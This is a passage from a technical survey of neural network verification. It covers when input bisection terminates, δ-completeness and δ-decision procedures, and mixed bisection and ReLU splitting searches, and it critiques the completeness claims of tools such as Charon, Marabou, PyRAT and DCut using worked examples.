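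- There is a factor λ below 1 such that both halves of a cut box always have a diameter less than λ times that of the box.
- There is a constant K such that the set of outputs computed for a box always has a diameter less than K times that of the box.

According to the Charon paper, the second assumption holds for intervals and zonotopes. Avoiding cuts along a box's border does not guarantee the first, although the paper presents it as an easy way to do so. If a rule halves only x, a unit square and its successive descendants have diameters 1.414, 1.118, 1.031 and 1.008. The ratio between successive diameters approaches 1, so no fixed λ < 1 works. With this rule, Charon at δ = 0.01 would run forever on A + 0.1 ≥ 0, where every sample is at least 0.1. Halving the longest side of a box with d inputs does satisfy the assumption, with any λ above √(1 − 3/(4d)) (own arithmetic).

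The proof of termination, their Theorem 5.2, takes six steps. D stands for the diameter of the whole input region.

1. After k cuts, a box has a diameter below λ^k·D.
2. Its computed output set therefore has a diameter below K·λ^k·D.
3. Once k exceeds log_λ(δ/(2·K·D)), this is less than δ/2. The logarithm is positive because λ and the fraction are both below 1.
4. Take a box at that depth. If the attack returns an input with f(x*) ≤ δ, Charon reports it and stops.
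5. If it does not, the right class leads every other class at x* by more than δ. The network's output at x* belongs to the computed set, so every other member of the set differs from it by less than δ/2 in each score. The right class loses less than δ/2, a rival gains less than δ/2, and the right class stays ahead throughout the set.
6. The analysis has to establish exactly this, so it proves the property on the box.

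Charon therefore never cuts a box at that depth, and its search tree is finite. The learned policy can change the tree's size, but it can't make the tree infinite as long as the policy's cuts satisfy the first assumption.

Charon is also δ-complete (Theorem 5.4), meaning that if it does not verify the property, it returns a δ-counterexample, an input at which the right class leads some rival by at most δ. The proof is by induction over the recursive calls. Any input that a call returns either passed the check f(x*) ≤ δ or came from a call on one of the halves, to which the same argument applies. Charon is sound because it reports a proof only when its analysis has verified every box.

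### How deep the search can go

Suppose the input region is the unit cube in five dimensions, with K = 3 and δ = 0.01. The diameter is √5, or about 2.236. If Charon always halves the longest side, λ can be 0.922, and step 3 of the proof gives a depth of 89 cuts.

Counting the halvings directly gives a smaller number than the formula. The box's diameter must fall below δ/(2K) = 1/600. After ten full rounds, or 50 cuts, every side is 1/1024 long and the diameter is 1/458. Three more cuts bring it down to 1/617, so 53 halvings are enough, or 55 if only full rounds count. The formula gives more because it applies the weakest possible reduction, a factor of 0.922, to every cut. Five cuts at that factor would shrink the diameter to about two thirds, but a full round of five halves it (own arithmetic).

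In the worst case, a binary tree of depth 53 has about 9 × 10^15 leaves, so the theorem guarantees that the search ends, but not that it ends in a practical amount of time. Each halving of δ adds a round of five cuts, which multiplies the worst-case number of leaves by 32. A verifier that works with a single number f needs the computed range of f to be narrower than δ instead of δ/2. With the same K, this saves one round and reduces the depth to 48 cuts (own arithmetic).

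### True properties reported as broken

Because of the tolerance, Charon may report a true property as false if its margin lies between 0 and δ, as with M ≤ 1.005 and δ = 0.01. Bisection without a tolerance would prove that claim at level 7 (own arithmetic). Better attacks make these false alarms more likely, because they find the smallest values of f sooner.

Small margins are not rare, especially in benchmarks built by binary search, although Anderson and colleagues expect false alarms only under "certain pathological conditions". They point out that the user can choose δ as close to 0 as desired, but if the margin is exactly zero, no choice of δ leads to a proof, because the smallest value of f is below every positive δ. The extrapolated margin therefore helps in choosing δ. If the estimate is 0.01, it is worth trying again with δ = 0.001, but not if the estimate is 0.

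A verifier can avoid many false alarms by applying the tolerance only to boxes on which the computed range of f is narrower than δ. If such a box is still unproved, its lower bound is at most 0, so f is below δ throughout the box and the verifier can report any input in it. The search still ends. On M ≤ 1.005 the corner square closes at level 7, before its range of f is narrow enough for the tolerance to apply. However, a tight property now takes the full descent, where one lucky attack could have ended the search before (own arithmetic).

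The tolerance δ is also measured in units of the output, not as a distance between inputs, so a δ-counterexample need not lie near a real one. For M ≤ 1.005, no real one exists. Rescaling the last layer rescales f, so δ has to be rescaled by the same factor.

### The origin of δ-completeness

The idea comes from automated reasoning about real numbers. If formulas may contain the sine function, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula has a solution in real numbers. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) therefore set a weaker requirement. For a chosen δ, the program must return either "unsat", which means that the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the formula, called its δ-weakening, has one. The δ-weakening replaces each equation g = 0 by |g| ≤ δ. When both answers are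 true, the program may return either.

A verifier's query fits this scheme because a counterexample is a solution of f ≤ 0. Gao and colleagues rewrite this inequality as the equation −f − s = 0, with an extra variable s ≥ 0. The δ-weakening lets −f − s be as low as −δ, so f can be at most δ. "Unsat" therefore proves f > 0, and "δ-sat" corresponds to Charon's δ-counterexample. Either answer is allowed when the margin is between 0 and δ.

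Their proof that this weaker problem is always decidable needs no bounds on boxes. Applied to f ≤ 0, it uses a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any input and some nearby grid point, and computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2, the true value there is below 5δ/8, and the answer is "δ-sat". Otherwise every true value on the grid is at least 3δ/8, so f is above δ/8 everywhere, and the answer is "unsat". For M ≤ 1 with δ = 0.01, a grid spacing of 1/512 is fine enough, which takes 513² = 263,169 evaluations. Bisection that samples the centre of each box and uses the same tolerance stops within 25 boxes (own arithmetic).

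Gao and colleagues analyse a practical search, similar to bisection, that discards the parts of a box that can't contain a solution and cuts what remains. It returns "δ-sat" when it reaches a surviving box with all sides shorter than a width ε. They prove that a suitable ε exists for every δ if the discarding step never enlarges a box, never removes a real solution, and never leaves a box whose computed range rules out a solution. The search cuts only sides that are at least ε long, and each part must keep at least a fixed fraction of the side. This condition is stricter than the advice about borders given for Charon, because it prevents any coordinate from going uncut forever. Xiang and colleagues' algorithm also stops at a minimum width, but it returns "Uncertain" because that width isn't tied to a value of f.

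A companion paper, *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), covers formulas with any mixture of "for all" and "there exists". The related term "quasi-decidable" describes problems for which an algorithm must terminate only on instances whose answer stays the same under small enough perturbations. Plain bisection meets this condition because it terminates whenever the margin is nonzero.

A tolerance is less necessary for ReLU networks than for formulas with sines, for which no exact method exists. Splitting the phases decides every property of a ReLU network exactly, so a tolerance is needed only when a particular search method would otherwise stall. Gao and colleagues also argue for counting near misses as violations, because a system that small perturbations would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This argument is persuasive when a network barely respects a collision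 threshold, but less so for the property "output ≥ 0" when the output comes from a ReLU. No change to the weights could make that output negative, yet a δ-complete verifier may still report the property as violated.

A solver that is guaranteed to terminate can still be slow. Wei and colleagues timed dReal, a solver based on δ-decisions, on networks that certify the stability of a pendulum. Checking one of the required conditions took 0.06 seconds for a network with two layers, 55 seconds with three, and more than an hour with four.

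### Tolerance on the proof side

The verifier can instead accept a weaker bound as proof, closing a box once the lower bound on f is at least −ε and reporting only inputs with f < 0. This search also always ends if the bounds converge. Once the computed range of f on a box is narrower than ε, either the sampled value is negative and the verifier reports that input, or it is at least 0, so the lower bound is above −ε and the verifier closes the box (own arithmetic).

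This reverses the guarantees. Every reported counterexample is real, but a "proof" shows only f ≥ −ε, so a property that is false by less than ε can pass. For safety this is the worse error, since a false alarm wastes someone's time, while a missed violation stays in the system. The difference disappears if the user asks for the stricter property f ≥ ε, because a proof with tolerance ε then shows f ≥ 0.

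Loosening the threshold without also looking for counterexamples does not guarantee that the search terminates. With ε = 0.01, the false claim M ≤ 0.99 becomes M ≤ 1, which is tight, so only a sampled counterexample to the original claim can stop the search.

Another approach is to compute the minimum margin to within ε, as the general search of Bunel and colleagues does with its upper and lower limits. A positive lower limit proves the property and a negative upper limit refutes it, but if zero lies between them, the property stays undecided. Their pseudocode returns only the upper limit, u. The true minimum can be as low as u − ε, so a positive u proves the property only if it is greater than ε.

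Wei and colleagues report "success" when the lower limit is at least 0, and also when the gap between the limits is at most δ. In the second case the lower limit is still negative, so the search has shown only that their function Φ is at least −δ. They describe their goal as Φ ≥ 0 "to a prescribed accuracy", but a reader of the output can't tell the two kinds of success apart unless the lower limit is printed too.

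Testing the corners of each box introduces no tolerance and can settle some strict claims exactly, such as M < 1, but not |x − 1/3| > 0. A box with 784 inputs has far too many corners to test them all, but the verifier can test only the corner where its linear lower bound is smallest, which is (1, 1) for M. If a tight property is true, corner tests can't end the search because there is no counterexample to find.

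The four approaches give these results on M ≤ 1, with f = 1 − M, a tolerance of 0.01 and four-way splits (own calculations). The verifier samples centres except in the last row.

| Approach | Result on M ≤ 1 | What a "proof" shows | What a counterexample shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept f ≤ δ | level 6: reports an input with f = 0.0078 | f > 0 | f ≤ δ |
| Close at f ≥ −ε | level 6: "proved" | f ≥ −ε | f < 0 |
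| Stop at a gap of ε | level 7: margin between −0.0039 and 0.0039 | lower limit > 0 | upper limit < 0 |
| Test corners, no tolerance | never ends | f ≥ 0 | f < 0 |

### Leaving out a region where the property is tight by construction

Sometimes the user knows in advance where f is zero. For example, a Lyapunov function V shows that a controlled system is stable. It is zero at the equilibrium (the state where the system should come to rest) and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. Wei and colleagues build V by subtracting a network's value at the origin from its output, so V(0) = 0 exactly. Any search that has to prove V > 0 on a box containing the origin would stall.

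They therefore exclude a small ball around the origin. Their search drops any box that lies entirely inside the ball and handles all others as usual. For example, suppose the claim is |x − 1/3| > 0 and the user excludes the inputs within 0.01 of 1/3. After seven halvings, the box around 1/3 fits inside the excluded interval. The seven boxes split off along the way all close, so the search ends with eight leaves (own arithmetic).

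The excluded region must cover the whole tight set. Leaving out a small square at (1, 1) lets the search prove M ≤ 1 elsewhere, but M < 1 still fails along the rest of the top and right edges. The property also needs a positive margin along the border of the region. If f is zero on the border, a box that straddles it may never close. The search by Wei and colleagues then runs to its maximum depth and returns "unknown". Straddling boxes don't count towards its upper limit, so the gap test can't stop the search if only these boxes remain open. The theorem that bounds the number of iterations assumes that the excluded region is empty.

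How much the exclusion weakens the result depends on what the proof is for. For the condition that V decreases, Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.3 for the pendulum, whose angle ranges from −π to π, and the condition does fail in part of that ball. They therefore claim only that the system ends up within a bounded distance of the equilibrium and stays there, not that it converges. This is also the most they aim for under persistent outside disturbances. Their definition requires V > 0 everywhere except at the origin, but the check skips a small ball, and a "success" from the gap test shows only V ≥ −δ outside it. Running the search on V − 2δ would fix the problem outside the ball, because a success from the gap test would then show V ≥ δ there (own arithmetic).

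A designer who can choose which stability conditions to prove can also change them so that they are no longer tight. *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (2020) describes proof rules of this kind, which "robustify" the standard notions of a Lyapunov function so that a δ-decision procedure can check them. When the property is fixed by someone else and is tight, the verifier needs an exact method for the boxes that remain open, such as splitting their unstable neurons.

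## Combining bisection with ReLU splitting so that the search must end

Bisection usually settles most of the input region quickly and then stalls on a few boxes. ReLU splitting always ends, but it can create far too many subproblems. A search that uses both kinds of split in one tree ends for every ReLU network and every property, including tight ones, if the number of bisections on each path is limited and an exact method settles every leaf.

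### Why a mixed search tree is finite

In a mixed search, a subproblem consists of a box and a list of neurons with fixed phases. A bisection halves the box and leaves the list unchanged. A ReLU split keeps the box and adds one neuron to the list. Each subproblem therefore has at most two children.

A tree like this can be infinite only if it contains an infinite path. If infinitely many nodes lie below the root, then infinitely many lie below at least one of its two children. The same holds for that child, so repeating the argument gives an infinite path. This is a case of König's lemma.

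Let N be the number of neurons that are unstable on the whole input region. A path contains at most N ReLU splits, as long as every child keeps its parent's phases and neuron bounds. An infinite path would therefore consist, from some point on, of nothing but bisections. Either of two simple rules prevents this:

- The search makes at most B bisections on any path. The depth of the tree is then at most B + N.
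- While a subproblem has an unstable neuron, the search makes at most r bisections in a row before it splits a neuron. At most r bisections then precede each ReLU split, so the depth is at most (r + 1)N.

For an ACAS Xu network with all 300 neurons unstable, B = 20 limits the depth to 320, and r = 2 limits it to 900 (own arithmetic). Trees of these depths could have as many as 2^320 and 2^900 leaves, so the limits are of little use for predicting running time. But they hold for every margin, and no depth limit for pure bisection does.

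The second rule also requires the search to stop bisecting once a subproblem has no unstable neurons. The function f is then linear, and an LP finds its exact minimum under both the box and the phase inequalities, as in a search that splits only phases. Further bisection cannot replace the LP. In the active leaf of A, for example, f is x − y, and on a square of width w centred on the line x = y its minimum without the inequality x ≥ y is −w. This is negative at every width, whereas the LP includes the inequality and gives 0 without further bisection.

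If the tree is finite, the search ends regardless of the order in which it visits the nodes. The earlier depth-first search for a counterexample to M ≤ 1, with x between 0 and 2, got stuck in the left half of the box, where the claim is true and tight. Under either rule, the search closes the left half after finitely many steps and then finds M = 1.5 at the centre of the right half.

### Bisect to a fixed depth, then solve exactly

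The simplest design puts all the bisections first.

1. Bisect as usual, closing boxes that the bounds settle and stopping at any counterexample.
2. When a box has gone through D cuts and is still open, pass it to an exact solver. This can be ReLU splitting with an LP at each leaf, or a mixed integer program.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, report it. Otherwise close the box.

The search makes at most 2^D solver calls, and each call ends, so the search ends. The actual number of calls depends on how many boxes are still open at the hand-over depth. For M ≤ 1, only the corner square at (1, 1) is open at any depth. For A ≥ 0 with a lower line of slope 0 or 1, every square on the diagonal is open. I calculated the counts below for k levels of four-way splits before the hand-over.

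| Levels k | M ≤ 1: closed by bounds | M ≤ 1: handed over | A ≥ 0: closed by bounds | A ≥ 0: handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 | 126 | 64 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 2,046 | 1,024 |

The solver needs one ReLU split for each box it receives. On both claims, bisecting first only adds work, because one split at the root settles each. The design also refutes the strict claims M < 1 and |x − 1/3| > 0, on which bisection stalled, because the box that stays open contains a counterexample, which the solver returns.

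Bisecting the input before splitting ReLUs helps when it makes many neurons stable. If D cuts reduce the unstable neurons in each box from N to N′, the worst-case number of leaves changes from 2^N to 2^D · 2^N′, which is smaller if each cut stabilises more than one neuron on average (own arithmetic). A cut through one of five inputs can easily do so in a network with 300 neurons, but a cut through one pixel of an image usually can't.

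Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, choose between input splits and ReLU splits by scoring both on the same scale. Their verifier scores each unstable neuron by how much splitting it should tighten the final bound, both directly and through the relaxations of later neurons. With this score alone, the verifier could keep splitting inputs forever, so it considers them only down to a depth d, which the user sets. This is the cap with B = d, so the tree has depth at most d + N. Their completeness theorem depends on this cap, because the search must then end once it has split every ReLU neuron. They state every property with a strict inequality, so an LP solution with f = 0 is a true counterexample, and the argument covers tight properties too.

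In their LP, the encoding of phase constraints also matters before the leaves. While earlier neurons are still relaxed, the verifier has only an approximation of a split neuron's input, with some error. The LP gives each error its own variable, which all the constraints share. When they instead assumed the worst error in each constraint, the tool solved the same 75 problems on one digit classifier but explored an average of 82,966 branches instead of 8,643. At a leaf where every phase is fixed, the errors are zero and both encodings are exact, so the choice affects speed but not completeness.

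### Hand over when few neurons are unstable

A fixed bisection depth does not depend on how hard the remaining boxes are. The verifier can instead pass a box to the solver as soon as at most K of its neurons are unstable, so that each solver call has at most 2^K leaves. However, some boxes may never get down to K unstable neurons.

The search may never end if K is too small. Suppose M is written with two copies of its neuron, as x + 2·ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x), and the claim is M ≤ 1. On the corner square of width w, both copies are unstable and the upper bound is at least 1 + w. With K = 1, the search can therefore neither verify the square nor hand it over to ReLU splitting, however small the square gets. With K = 2, it hands over the whole region at the start (own arithmetic).

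Let Z be the largest number of neurons whose inputs are all exactly zero at the same point of the region. Then K = Z always suffices. The proof assumes that the search keeps cutting every coordinate and that the computed ranges shrink with the box, as they do for interval arithmetic (own derivation).

1. Suppose that the search had an infinite path. Its boxes lie inside one another, and their widths shrink to zero. Because the input region is closed and bounded, they have exactly one point x* in common.
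2. Consider the neurons whose inputs are not zero at x*. There are finitely many, so their inputs are all at least some distance g > 0 from zero.
3. On a box of width w around x*, the computed range of each neuron's input is at most L·w wide, for some constant L, and contains the neuron's true input at x*. Once w is less than g/L, the range can't reach zero, so all these neurons are stable.
4. Only the neurons that are exactly zero at x* can still be unstable. There are at most Z of them, so with K ≥ Z the search hands the box over, and the path ends.

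This proof does not use the margin. The search can still end with a smaller K, because the bounds may close the boxes around the critical point. It fails to end only if those boxes stay open, as they do when the property is tight there and the bounds are inexact.

In a network with d inputs, Z is usually at most d. If d + 1 neurons are all zero at some input x, and every parameter except their biases (the constants that the neurons add) is fixed, then x determines those biases layer by layer, because each bias has to cancel the rest of its neuron's input. Since x has only d dimensions, the combinations of d + 1 biases that can arise this way have zero volume, and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1 (own derivation). For a typical network with five inputs, K = 5 is therefore enough, and each solver call has at most 32 leaves.

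Structured networks can break this pattern. If a network has no biases, every neuron is zero when all inputs are zero, so Z can equal the total number of ReLU neurons. Duplicate neurons also raise Z. Since users rarely know Z, the safe version of the rule passes a box to the solver when at most K neurons are unstable or after D cuts, whichever comes first. The limit of D cuts guarantees that the search ends, and K only determines how early the solver takes over.

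### Give each new subproblem more time

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has a split-and-conquer mode that tries the complete solver on every subproblem and splits a subproblem only when the solver runs out of time, without counting cuts or neurons. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes this mode in detail.

1. Divide the problem into a few subproblems and give each a time limit T₀.
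2. Take a subproblem from the queue and run the solver on it until it finishes or reaches the limit.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, report it and stop. If it proves the property on the subproblem, drop the subproblem.
4. If time runs out, divide the subproblem into several parts, give each part F times the old limit, and put them in the queue.
5. When the queue is empty, report that the property holds.

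The parts can come from cutting an input's range or from fixing a neuron's phase. Wu and colleagues say it is well known, without giving a proof, that the procedure is sound and complete if the solver is and the parts always cover the whole subproblem. They add that it terminates for F > 1 under "modest assumptions", which they don't specify.

The main assumption is that some fixed time T is enough for the solver to finish any subproblem that can arise. After k rounds of splitting, the time limit is T₀·F^k, which is at least T once k reaches log_F(T/T₀). From then on no subproblem times out, so the tree is finite.

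Such a T exists for a solver that splits phases. On any box, its search tree has at most 2^N leaves, and each LP has the same number of variables and constraints. If numbers have fixed length, this bounds the solving time. With exact fractions, each halving can add a binary digit to a bound of the box, so the LPs get slower with depth. But the slowdown is at most polynomial in k, and F^k eventually outgrows any polynomial (own derivation).

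The time limit must grow without bound. With F = 1 the limit stays at T₀, and if T₀ is shorter than the time the solver needs to check M ≤ 1 on a square, every square that touches (1, 1) times out, however small it is, and the search never ends. Limits that increase but only approach 60 seconds, such as 30, 45, 52.5 and 56.25, fail in the same way on a box that needs 61 seconds.

This design needs weaker conditions on the splitting than pure bisection does. The search still ends if the rule neglects a coordinate, the bounds fail to converge or the margin is zero, because the solver could have finished the original problem without any splitting. The purpose of the splits is to save time and spread the work over several processors.

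In experiments, Wu and colleagues set F to 1.5, divided each timed-out subproblem into 4 parts, and set T₀, in seconds, to 10% of the network's size. T₀ is 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network if size means its 300 ReLU neurons. The limit first exceeds an hour after 12 rounds of splitting. If every subproblem timed out until then, the 8 initial subproblems on an 8-core machine would have become 134 million (own arithmetic). The procedure relies on most parts being much easier to solve than the whole.

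Wu and colleagues also prove that when the property is true, fewer than 1/N of the calls time out, where N here is the number of parts per split. Those calls can still take most of the running time. Suppose one subproblem times out in each of the first five rounds and every other call takes one second. Only 5 of 28 calls time out, but they take 396 of the 419 seconds (own arithmetic).

They compared the two ways of dividing a problem on three sets of networks, allowing one hour per problem. The unpartitioned solver ran on one core and the others on eight. The table gives the total number of problems each version solved, counting both true and false properties.

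| Networks | Inputs | Problems | No partitioning | Input cuts | ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet (aircraft position from images) | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Digit classifiers | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On the image networks, splitting inputs on eight cores solved fewer problems than running the plain solver on one. All three versions would eventually finish, so the results compare running time, not termination. Wu and colleagues explain that when a network has many inputs, narrowing one of them fixes few neurons as active or inactive, so each subproblem is nearly as hard as the original and the time already spent is lost. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which applies the same mode to networks whose neurons output only a sign, also recommends input splitting only for networks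 with few inputs.

### Choose either split at every node

A verifier can also choose at each subproblem whether to split the input box or fix a ReLU's phase, and run an exact step between splits. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such an architecture. Each subproblem has a box, a partial list of ReLU phases, a set of linear constraints and a log of proofs. If the linear constraints don't settle the subproblem, it goes to an "exactness gate".

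1. Ask an exact solver for a point that satisfies the linear constraints and violates the property, with all unstable neurons still relaxed.
2. If no such point exists, close the subproblem.
3. If one exists, run the network on its input. If the property really fails there, report the counterexample.
4. Otherwise, find the neurons whose outputs at that point differ from the true ReLU. Require exact behaviour from at least one of them and return to step 1.
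5. If the budget runs out or the solver times out, defer, which sends the subproblem back for splitting.

The gate makes neurons exact only where a false counterexample shows that this is needed. Each return to step 1 makes at least one more neuron exact, so Gokavarapu can prove that the number of these returns is at most the number of unstable neurons, provided that the solver never times out.

Besides a proof or a counterexample, the theorem allows a third outcome, in which the gate defers because it has found a point where every neuron behaves exactly but the property still holds. This can't happen if the violated property is encoded exactly, because such a point would be a real run of the network that violates the property. It can happen on tight properties if the encoding is loose. For example, the violation of M ≤ 1 is M > 1, but a solver without strict inequalities has to use M ≥ 1.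 The gate then finds (1, 1), where M is exactly 1, and defers. Further splitting doesn't help, since every subproblem that touches the top or right edge of the square contains such a point, even after the neuron's phase is fixed (own derivation).

The paper's rules of proof allow a verifier to close these subproblems, because a lower bound of 0 on the margin counts as proof of safety. But the printed propagation step closes a subproblem only if its constraints contradict one another. An implementation should minimise f on each leaf and compare the minimum with 0, instead of checking whether any point satisfies f ≤ 0.

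The completeness theorem also assumes that the splitting "eventually enumerates all phase assignments", which the algorithm doesn't enforce. The algorithm uses bound widths and violation scores to choose between splitting a phase and cutting the box, and the exact check is optional. If the scores always lead it to cut the box, the corner square for M ≤ 1 stays open until the resource limit is reached, and the answer is "unknown". Either of the two rules that limit bisections would satisfy the assumption. As printed, the main algorithm also returns "unknown" when no open subproblems remain, so a program that followed it literally could never report a proof. A shorter variant in the same paper returns the correct answer in that case. It splits only if the exact solver gives no answer, and with a fixed time limit for that solver it can run forever, like split-and-conquer with F = 1.

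Gokavarapu proposes a protocol for evaluating the architecture but did not test it, and the paper includes no code. Its one worked example has a single input and two ReLU neurons, with output y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1/2 − x) for x between 0 and 1. The claim y ≤ 1 is tight, since y reaches 1 at x = 1, but the example shows only that y ≥ 1.1 is impossible, and the linear constraints are enough to show this without the gate.

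### Mistakes that undo the guarantee

Cutting the input can loosen the bounds on A in a child. For example, a later neuron that receives A + 0.1 is stable on the unit square, where its lower bound is 0.1, but a cut at x = 1/2 lowers that bound to about −0.07 (own arithmetic) and makes the neuron unstable. Unless the search keeps the parent's bounds, N in both depth limits therefore has to be the total number of ReLU neurons, as in a search that splits only phases.

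Discarding the list of fixed phases when a bisection creates a new box does more harm. Suppose A is written with two copies of its neuron, as 3·ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) − z with z = x − y, and the search alternates between bisections and ReLU splits, always splitting the copy with weight 3 first. If the search keeps the phases, it reaches a leaf after at most four levels, and the LP closes the leaf. If each bisection erases the phases, both copies are unstable again on every box that the diagonal crosses. The search then splits the same copy repeatedly, the bounds in both halves stay negative, and the path never ends (own arithmetic).

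The constraints passed to the exact solver also matter. If the solver receives the box without the phases, it repeats some work but still gives a correct answer. If it receives the linear formulas for the phases without their inequalities, it may return a false counterexample, such as (0, 1) for A ≥ 0, which the verifier can detect only by running the network on it.

Mixed searches often store facts derived in one branch for use in others. A verifier becomes unsound, not just incomplete, if it reuses a fact outside the box where it holds. For example, the neuron of M can't be inactive in the box where x is at most 1/4 and y is at least 3/4. If the search records this as a fact about the whole network, it will discard every other subproblem in which the neuron is inactive. It would then report a proof of the false claim that M ≤ 0.9 for x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.9, because the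 claim fails only where x is above 0.9, and the neuron is inactive there (own arithmetic). Gokavarapu's rule for merging the bounds from two halves of a region can lead to this mistake, because the theorem allows "global" reuse of a bound that holds only on that region. An earlier lemma in the paper requires stored facts to hold on the entire input domain, and an implementation should follow the lemma.

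Some verifiers limit the search depth or the number of iterations and return "unknown" or "timeout" when they reach the limit. Xiang and colleagues set a minimum box width, and ReluVal sets an iteration threshold. The search then always ends and stays sound, but it is no longer complete. For M ≤ 1, completeness takes very little extra work, because the search leaves only one box undecided, however low the limit is, and one ReLU split settles it.

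### What current tools do when bisection stalls

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) makes the broadest claim. It says that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is complete for ReLU networks whenever it uses branch and bound, since "provided an infinite timeout it will always give an answer". The claim covers branch and bound on both the inputs and the ReLU neurons. The input version splits a box repeatedly until the analysis proves every part or finds a violation, and the paper describes no exact solver for boxes that remain undecided. The PyRAT team repeats the claim in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), where it says that it uses input splitting on smaller networks and problems.

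The claim is false for input splitting. PyRAT's zonotope analysis bounds an unstable ReLU from above with the usual straight line, so its upper bound for M on the corner square is 1 + w/2 at every width w, and the search never proves M ≤ 1 (own arithmetic). PyRAT itself uses M, with different variable names, to simplify the analysis of max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values. It rewrites max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b.

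PyRAT's ReLU splitting has a narrower gap. It adds the phase inequalities to its zonotopes and handles them with multipliers tuned by gradient ascent. As with β-CROWN, the active leaf of A closes only if the ascent reaches the best multiplier exactly (own arithmetic). The paper also describes hybrid zonotopes, which represent a ReLU network exactly and leave the decision to a mixed integer solver. They could settle the open boxes, but according to the paper they work only on small networks, and it does not present them as a fallback for a stalled search.

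*PREMAP* (2024) makes a precise completeness claim for an algorithm that checks whether a property holds on at least a given share of the inputs. The algorithm can split either inputs or ReLU neurons. One proposition states that it is sound with input splitting, and another states that it is sound and complete with ReLU splitting on piecewise linear networks.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the team's description of α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition. The description makes no completeness claim. According to it, the tool combines branch and bound with phase constraints through β-CROWN, and uses a mixed integer program on smaller networks. It doesn't mention input bisection or what happens when bounds stop improving. Among the papers on which the tool builds, Xu and colleagues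 call an LP when further splits no longer help. The completeness theorems in their paper and in the β-CROWN paper are about splitting ReLU neurons, so a user who runs a bisecting configuration can't rely on either. The mixed integer program would settle a tight property on a small network, provided that the configuration calls it.

According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, nnenum, from Stony Brook University, starts from the exact network and gradually relaxes more neurons, while their own verifier starts from a relaxed network and makes it more exact. They count nnenum among the complete tools. They describe no input bisection in it, so the question of a stalled bisection doesn't arise.

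Venus divides a verification problem into parts and gives each one to a mixed integer solver. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), its developers call it complete for ReLU networks and say that the parts need fewer integer variables than the whole problem. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Venus also refines the input region. Because the solver is exact, a part with zero margin can't stay undecided forever. The completeness claim then depends on Venus dividing the problem only finitely many times, and neither description gives the rule that ensures this.

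Marabou has the clearest answer to the termination question, because it gives a box it has not solved a longer time limit and a complete solver. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still offers split-and-conquer, which divides a problem by cutting input ranges or splitting neurons. By default it cuts input ranges only if the network has at most ten inputs. It also offers a portfolio mode, in which every processor works on the same undivided problem with a different random seed. Wu and colleagues state that both ways of dividing are sound, complete and certain to terminate. The proof from growing time limits supports this as long as the user leaves F, the factor by which the limits grow, above 1 and the underlying solver is complete.

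## Cutting the input along a neuron's switching surface

Bisection stalls on M because the neuron stays unstable in every box that touches the corner (1, 1). A verifier can instead cut the input region along the line y = x, where the neuron changes phase. The neuron then has only one phase on each side, as after a ReLU split. The subproblems are still regions of the input space, so the verifier can still use the fast bound propagation of a bisecting tool.

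### Why halving never separates the phases

A neuron's switching surface is the set of inputs where z, the value the neuron receives, is zero. In the first layer, z is a linear function of the network's inputs, so the surface is flat. In the unit square it is a straight line. Bisection cuts only at right angles to a coordinate axis, so one cut can match the surface of x − 1/2, but not the slanted surfaces of most neurons, which depend on several inputs.

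For y − x, no finite number of axis-parallel cuts makes the neuron stable in every box. Suppose finitely many boxes cover the square. The diagonal has infinitely many points, so some box contains two different ones, (a, a) and (b, b). That box also contains (a, b) and (b, a), which lie on opposite sides of the line y = x, so the neuron is unstable there (own derivation).

Anderson and colleagues restrict Charon to cuts of the form "coordinate d equals c" because an oblique cut may leave pieces that can't be represented by its intervals and zonotopes. Charon can move a cut away from the middle, so it could separate the phases of x − 1/3, but not those of y − x. Cutting the unit square along its diagonal, for example, gives two triangles, which are neither boxes nor zonotopes because they aren't centrally symmetric. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* likewise describes splitting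 as an operation whose pieces have the same type as the original set.

Charon's termination proof also would not apply to oblique cuts, because it assumes that every cut reduces the diameter by a fixed factor. Cutting a unit square along its diagonal gives two triangles with a longest side of √2, which is also the diameter of the square (own arithmetic). An oblique cut makes progress by stabilising a neuron, and may not reduce the region's diameter.

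### How DCut proves M ≤ 1

Hjort and Rezine built a tool called DCut that encloses each piece in a tilted box. It handles a subproblem as follows.

1. As in any branch and bound, it runs bound propagation and tests one input, such as the middle of the region. The propagation also gives a lower and an upper formula for each neuron's input, both linear in the network's inputs.
2. If the subproblem is still open, DCut picks an unstable neuron, using a score based on the neuron's bounds and weights.
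3. It replaces the input coordinates with new ones, the first of which is proportional to the neuron's formula.
4. For each piece, LPs check that the piece contains an input and find the range of every new coordinate. These LPs contain only the network's inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are much smaller than LPs that encode the whole network.

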